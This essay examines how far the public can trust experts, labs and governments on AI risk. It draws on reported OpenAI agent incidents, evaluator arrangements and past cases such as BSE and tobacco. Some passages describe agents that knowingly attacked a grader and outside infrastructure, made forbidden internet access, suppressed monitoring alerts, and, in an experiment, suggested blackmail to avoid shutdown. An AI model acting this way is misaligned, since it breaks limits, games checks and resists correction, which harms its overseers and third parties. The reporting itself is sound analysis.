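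The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July claim that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. Forlini had written in July that the models may not even have thought of their work as cheating. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, and joined in anyway. The August account is worse for OpenAI than the July accounts, which suggested an over-eager tool, because agents that knowingly break rules are harder to fix with clearer instructions.

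OpenAI set limits on the investigation. The three investigators spent a total of six days at its offices and took no payment. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary under the same title that OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

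In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied its report, OpenAI admits that an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that team had seen. Axios put the earlier sightings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), while OpenAI's post mentions them halfway down.

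The investigators' remit did not cover late May or OpenAI's own response, so the admission rests on OpenAI's word. It is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own carelessness, but no outsider has checked whether there were other signs. OpenAI's main reassurance also rests on its word. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the settings used in the public ChatGPT. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

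Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that the report contained essentially none of the models' own reasoning. This is fair, but OpenAI's post of the same day has many extracts from that reasoning, including one in which an agent calls its attack "arguably unauthorized".

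A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. It proposed that a quick, narrow investigation could give the public the basic facts while a full one took weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

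One of the investigators expressed more alarm when writing personally. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The joint report contains the evidence for that alarm but is much drier. Readers who want to know what experts believe may have to look beyond documents that several people and a lab had to agree on.

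### Slower disclosures

OpenAI went public about Hugging Face one day after making the connection, but it took longer to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

The difference may be that Hugging Face had already told the public and the police about the attack, so somebody would probably have traced it to OpenAI before long. OpenAI seems to have faced no such pressure in the Medicare case. A kinder explanation is that OpenAI was reviewing months of old activity in August and needed time to be sure what it had found. Its internal messages would show which explanation is right, but they are not public.

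On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give full details and answered subpoenas largely with material that was already public. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), which relies on NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public, or roughly a third if both numbers are right.

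CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which invites people to imagine 80 attacks of that size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the allegations. A lab that watched its agents less closely would have had fewer cases to report, so the number is a poor way to compare OpenAI with its rivals.

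OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described the company's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent". OpenAI has published a good deal about the attack, and an outside team has published more with OpenAI's help. This doesn't contradict Bonta's complaint, which is partly about incidents that nobody outside the company had heard of.

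The suit also uses OpenAI's own warnings as evidence against it. Bonta noted that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This supports his claim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's recent disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its recent research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

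If courts accept this argument, warnings will cost labs more, and by Spence's reasoning the warnings they still give should be more believable. But labs' lawyers may advise them to give fewer, and the public would then hear less from the people who see the dangers first. A legal duty to report incidents would avoid this, because a lab could not protect itself by keeping quiet.

### Labs that warn and lobby

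In its August post, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and promised to pace capabilities development when safety required it. Amodei wrote about the same theme in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as did employees in their letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

The industry's political spending supports a different message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. These American political committees, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry insiders including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

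Someone at OpenAI could sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that talk of extinction encourages violence. A promise to slow down when necessary is harder to reconcile with funding committees that want fewer restrictions on the industry. A lab's actions on legislation are the better guide to how far it means its warnings.

The super PACs also allege that regulation would favour Anthropic, which does have some ties to the campaign for AI safety. Two of the campaign's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, so a warning from a group that either man funds is not entirely independent of Anthropic's own warnings. Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

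Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who was prepared to give up his equity, also worries about campaigners' ties to the labs. He denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help the labs, but sees a risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

OpenAI also has a more reassuring message. The Los Angeles Times quotes an essay in which Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that the future will be safer if many people have powerful AI and society builds up its "resilience". They compare this with making driving safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The newspaper's summary of the comparison doesn't mention redesigning cars. The argument may be right, but it favours a company that sells AI to as many people as possible, and it moves much of the work of safety from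 AI developers to everyone else.

### Governments that promote and prosecute

California has a large financial interest in the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 per cent of all American venture capital. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit of billions of dollars into a surplus. A lawsuit against OpenAI from a state with that much to lose deserves more attention than one from a state with no AI industry.

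The attorney general, however, does not have to balance the budget. Californians elect him separately from the governor, and suing an unpopular company may help him with voters. His account of the attack also suits a prosecutor. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety, which a court order against OpenAI could address. OpenAI had presented the attack as a warning about what AI agents everywhere would soon be able to do, which would call for a rule for the whole industry. Both accounts could be true, since the agents were unusually capable and OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

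Other states have taken action against OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details of the attack, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI on other grounds, including claims that ChatGPT harms children.

Californians have heard President Trump dismiss guardrails on AI and their attorney general, Rob Bonta, call OpenAI a public nuisance. Trump's remark contains nothing that anyone could check. Bonta has made specific allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court with documents that neither side would otherwise publish. The lawsuit may inform the public better than any government campaign, even if California loses.

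People also move between government and the industry's campaigns. David Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and has since launched his own AI super PAC. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. Burnham has called for independent checks, but Britain has no legal power to demand access to a model.

### Paid persuasion

Campaigners have begun paying people with large online audiences to talk about AI risk. According to the Inquirer, all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

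The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it started a media programme last year, and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. A separate scheme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their work during that time was about AI's effects on society, including subjects such as jobs as well as catastrophe.

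Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for the episode. He says he takes a range of views on AI seriously, but his own inclination is that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI paid for the subject and the audience, but Green did not adopt its view. His viewers are better off knowing both who paid for the episode and what he thinks, since they can't infer his opinion from the sponsorship.

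Creators also have a reason to exaggerate even without sponsors, because it can bring them more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment at Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the paper but drew attention to its most extreme detail. Millions of people therefore heard a lab's evidence from someone they may have taken for an independent critic.

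View counts are a weak guide to influence, because a view may last only a few seconds and people who watch a favourite presenter may barely notice the argument. The effect on politicians may be greater. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money on both sides has polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, while AI's effect on civil rights gets less attention than it needs.

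Some news organisations also have financial ties to AI developers. The Inquirer's article, which appears to have come from the Washington Post, includes a note that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Without the note, readers might not have known to consider whether the partnership influenced the coverage. The article treats campaigners and industry with roughly equal scepticism and shows no obvious sign of such influence.

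## Studies of the experts: who is independent, and of what

Nearly all experts, including those the public regards as independent, rely on others for money, access to AI systems, permission to publish or their appointment. The table compares six bodies on these four tests of independence.

| Body | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can hold back findings | Who appoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
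| The MIT team that studied 200 companies' disclosures | A bank; some other funders are among the companies studied | Nobody, because it used public documents | The team, though the bank reviewed the design | The university |
| METR | Donors, including the UK AI Security Institute | The labs | Labs can redact confidential details | The labs, for work inside them |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The labs, voluntarily | The British government | The British government |
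| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | Mostly nobody, because it reviews published research | The expert authors | Britain chose the chair; about 30 countries nominated advisers |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The United Nations | Mostly nobody, for the same reason | The panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Future of Life Institute | Philanthropists | Nobody, for models on public sale | Nobody outside the institute | Its own board |

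About 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence for the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Both groups are fairly independent of the labs, but neither can look inside one, so most of what they know about new models comes from papers that the labs or their evaluators chose to publish.

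METR has access inside AI developers. Most of its money comes from philanthropy, including about $17 million announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, within limits, but METR now refuses gifts from anyone who works at a frontier lab.

METR still depends on AI developers for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three, produced without a company's involvement, all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could evaluate without the developers' help because anyone can download them. OpenAI or Anthropic could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing access to unreleased models.

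Some of the bodies in the table are also connected to one another. The UK AI Security Institute funds METR and runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The three bodies have different staff and reach their own conclusions, but the same warning from all three counts as fewer than three separate opinions.

### Why independent experts are scarce

Much AI research needs computers and models that companies own. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had data on, twice their share in 2019.

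Companies also hire most new AI PhDs. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 per cent took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004.

Experts who stay in universities may still take companies' money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that about half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The figure is now five years old, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a conclusion to please a funder. But the public should not assume that a computer science professor is financially independent of these companies.

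There are few evaluators outside universities. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the problem is that nobody has worked out who should pay evaluators. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, which audits AI companies, refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives, and took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind.

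Governments can make independent evaluators less dependent on labs for access. MINT Research notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, however, and Carly Tryens of AVERI complains that such rules require secure audits without explaining how to carry them out.

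### The British institute and its government

The UK AI Security Institute has a good claim to be independent of industry. Taxpayers fund it, so it can publish an unwelcome result without losing a customer, and no lab chooses its staff. Its independence is weakest on access, because it can test unreleased models only with the labs' permission. It also recruits from the companies it examines. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

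The AI Security Institute's claim to be independent of government policy is much weaker, because it is part of the UK's science and technology ministry. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

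Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is a reasonable defence, since dangerous capabilities were already central to its testing. But ministers had still decided which harms a public body would study, and people denied loans by a biased algorithm can expect less help from the institute. The four tests can miss this kind of influence, because a ministry that chooses what is studied may never need to suppress a finding.

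The institute can still give a government bad news. Its November letter on the rising risks was inconvenient for ministers who want growth. But Burnham had asked for the letter, so it shows little about what would happen to a warning that a prime minister wanted to keep quiet.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

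The argument for such access is that outsiders have been testing models too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo, an evaluation company, had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates on the public record support the argument.

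Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit.

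Anthropic published its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says the six evaluators have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

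Those terms are better than the labs' opening position. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. For now, the terms apply only to METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is on a lower tier and needs approval to publish.

Secrecy also makes it harder for METR to catch mistakes by its team embedded at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six-person team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, and METR has long been strict about confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

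The terms leave the authority with Anthropic. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, a comparison Anthropic admits is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic has no legal obligation to keep METR.

A separate METR review, which began before Amodei's essay, shows that outsiders may be able to pass on little of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

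Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. Even if both his reasons are sincere, readers can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect only the company. METR did at least publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

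METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR's access has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic publicly.

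Dependence can have smaller effects. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced how it ran the project. It let them withdraw silently and set a high bar for contesting their redactions. Readers could not have noticed either effect if METR had not disclosed them.

Money is a bigger worry with Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may not count as dependent under Anthropic's standard. But a group of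 evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab, and Accenture would not meet that stricter standard.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each the access its particular assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, and the quoted terms support his argument.

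Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitoring system, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

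Outside evaluators also depend on employees feeling able to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot settle it without the internal record. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less, however good their formal access is.

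Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks the debate about auditing has got ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post in her own name, Cotra (2026) notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can sign off a company's books because accountants agree on how to check them, but an embedded evaluator of AI has to rely much more on judgement. The public therefore needs to see more of the evidence, much of which the labs redact.

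Experts' access to the labs has been worthwhile so far, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's account of how fast the company is moving. A legal right of access, which no lab could withdraw, would keep that benefit and make the experts much less dependent on the labs.

### What AI researchers worry about

Evaluators and chief executives are a tiny part of the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, a team from University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They sent the survey in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words.

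The most common worry was malicious use, at just 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Smaller shares named hype (5.1) and bias (4.5). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, a closely related concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate with extreme promises and threats, while most researchers regard AI as a more normal technology. Their survey supports the second claim better than the first. They assume that a few voices dominate, and may well be right, but they did not count who gets quoted in the press or invited by ministers.

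The 3 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction may still worry more about scams, which are already happening. The AI researchers who gave a median estimate of 5 per cent in 2023 could therefore have answered this survey the same way its respondents did. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities because they think it hides uncertainty and treats researchers as fortune-tellers. Asking only for people's top worry also hides how seriously they take the worries they rank second.

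The final data include only 4.3 per cent of the people the team invited, and the team accepts that people who chose to reply are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The answers also date from two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Nine per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent in a 2023 survey of the British public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. People who tell pollsters that they trust independent experts may not realise how optimistic those experts are.

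Employers seem to affect some of researchers' opinions and not others. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But 43 per cent of them wanted AI companies to have to get creators' explicit permission before training on their work, a rule that would not suit their employers. The share in universities was similar, at 47 per cent.

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

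Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

Experts who knew less about AI safety worried less. Field tested them on terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

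The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about the subject, rather than the reverse. Field gave participants a short text, in some cases a warning about advanced AI, and found no significant change in their views, though one short text is unlikely to teach people a whole literature.

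The sample is a problem too, because about one in ten of the people invited replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from the fellowship that paid for the survey. The abstract also wrongly states that only 21 per cent of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, but both sides had gaps in their knowledge, so a citizen can't settle the matter by deciding that one group is better informed.

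### What a citizen can infer from the dispute

Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the risk is high. Two experts have separate evidence, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the risk is high or low. If one warns and the other doesn't, their opinions cancel out by Bayes' rule, and the citizen's estimate stays at 30 per cent.

Opposing opinions do not cancel out if one expert is worse at telling high risk from low. Suppose the second expert would give reassurance 80 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent when it is high. The first expert's warning alone would raise the citizen's estimate to 63 per cent, and the second expert's reassurance should then lower it only to 56 per cent.

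Field asked experts to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers' careers depend on the risk being serious, and industry careers depend on AI being welcome, so academics may have the least stake in the answer. But many academics take industry money or hope for industry jobs, and 70 per cent of those in Field's study had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence.

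A citizen should also check what the experts disagree about. METR and Anthropic differed only over a warning threshold, but someone who read just that they disagreed might have thought the dispute was about catastrophe.

Experts can also agree on precautions while disagreeing about the danger. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that those risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

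## Earlier risks: what inquiries found about official and industry reassurance

People have often had to decide whether to believe a warning or a reassurance while experts disagreed. For some older risks, the outcome is now known, and inquiries, company archives and interviews have revealed what officials and companies knew when they made their public statements.

### British beef

Vets in Britain identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. In February 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that a danger to humans was most unlikely, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion for years but mostly left out the warning. In May 1990, days after news that a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture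 minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, said publicly that people might be at risk from BSE, and officials treated him as a scaremonger. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Nearly 180 people in Britain have since died of the new form.

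The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, examined events up to the day of that announcement. It concluded that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and were so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance. The inquiry judged this campaign a mistake. When the announcement came, the public felt betrayed. Just Food, a trade publication, reported another criticism, that the government had delayed early action by taking too long to appoint expert committees.

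The inquiry found that the Ministry of Agriculture did not have a policy of putting farmers first, although its job was to promote British farming as well as protect consumers. Citizens therefore could not have protected themselves by asking whether officials were lying. Officials who fear panic will reassure people whether the risk is high or low, so even sincere reassurance from them is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

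In 2000 the government gave responsibility for food safety to a new body outside the ministry, the Food Standards Agency. Within about a year, Just Food credited the agency with providing the independent and straightforward advice that had been missing during the crisis, though it was rather early to judge. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, is still part of the ministry that promotes AI.

The officials' fear of over-reaction had some basis. In 2000, epidemiologists' estimates of how many people would eventually fall ill still ranged from under a hundred to more than 100,000. The true figure has turned out to be near the bottom of that range, so the worst warnings were badly wrong too.

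### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The same ministry was in charge in May 1986, when rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the British hills. Scientists and ministers at first called the effects negligible. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, on 13 May the ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from Cumbria, 50% above the level at which it was supposed to act. It banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area on 20 June, more than five weeks later. Officials said the ban would last three weeks and then extended it indefinitely. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

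For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers in the Lake District about the scientists who had advised them. The scientists had based their forecast of how caesium would behave on alkaline clay soils, which bind it so that plants cannot take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil to the grass, to the sheep and back to the soil. The mistake became apparent only over the two years after the forecast.

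Scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until contamination levels fell. Those who did so faced extra costs and lost compensation because they had not sold in time. Officials also suggested moving lambs down to the cleaner valley pastures, which one farmer said would be "reduced to a desert in days".

In one trial, researchers spread the mineral bentonite on fenced plots of hillside to test whether it would bind the caesium. The farmers told them that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored this warning but later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

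The false forecast also damaged the scientists' credibility on the source of the caesium. Many farmers suspected that some of it came from Sellafield, the nuclear plant nearby. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of two forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about twice as much of the long-lived form as of the short-lived one, while older material from Sellafield had about ten times as much. When Wynne asked sceptical farmers why they did not accept this, many talked about a fire at the plant in 1957 and the secrecy that followed. He first thought they had not answered his question, but then realised that they were judging the scientists' claim by how the authorities had treated them over the fire.

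They were partly right. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest included fallout from weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so this did not prove that Sellafield was the main source.

Few farmers said any of this in public, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant. Wynne thinks they would have been counted as "don't knows" in an attitude survey. The same could be true of people in a town where a data centre or an AI company is the main employer.

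Wynne lists seven questions by which lay people judge experts, including whether the experts' predictions come true, whether they pay attention to what other people know, and whether they admit mistakes. Only one of the seven, about affiliations, overlaps with the tests of independence, so a scientist could pass all of those tests and still lose a community's trust by ignoring its members.

Wynne met the farmers after the damage, so he could not measure how far their trust had fallen. He argues that they had privately doubted the authorities for years, which is plausible, but people also remember old grievances better when they have a new one. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book that took Wynne's study as a model, called it hardly surprising that people interviewed after a local environmental problem were suspicious of experts.

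### The tobacco companies' "Frank Statement"

The American tobacco companies had much less excuse for their reassurances than the ministry scientists in Cumbria, who were wrong about the soil. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* dates the first important paper linking smoking with lung cancer to 1939, and its confirmation in a leading medical journal to 1950.

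The companies responded in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which reached an estimated 43 million Americans. It questioned the research, told smokers that cigarettes were safe, and promised to pay for impartial research into whether they were harmful. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund this research. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it, because they could use it to create doubt.

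Brandt's *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) argues that the strategy depended on ties between the industry and academics. A company spokesman who doubted that smoking caused cancer would have convinced few people, but a professor who expressed the same doubt was more credible. The public could not easily find out who paid for the professor's research.

In *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions*, Cummings, Morley and Hyland (2002) compared the industry's promises with the companies' internal papers and found that the industry had kept none of its promises. The papers show scepticism within the industry about the scientific value of its own research programme. The companies often withheld findings that implicated smoking, and knew that their customers were misinformed.

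The public had heard otherwise from an independent source since at least 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking. But the industry's research body survived until a legal settlement with American states in 1998. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* adds that a court ruling in 2006, 52 years after the advertisement, banned the companies from re-creating it in another form.

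Governments also lent tobacco companies some credibility. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how the companies ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking, typically with governments. Internal documents revealed that the real purpose was to fight regulation, and evaluators found that the programmes either made no difference or increased smoking. A 1989 planning document from a British-based company shows that it knew voluntary agreements didn't work, and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain access to ministers.

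### Trust during the Covid-19 pandemic

None of these cases includes a good measurement of trust before and after. Researchers at University College London got one by chance in 2020, because they were already surveying people in Britain when a political scandal broke. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used about 40,000 adults' ratings, from 1 to 7, of their confidence in their government's handling of the epidemic.

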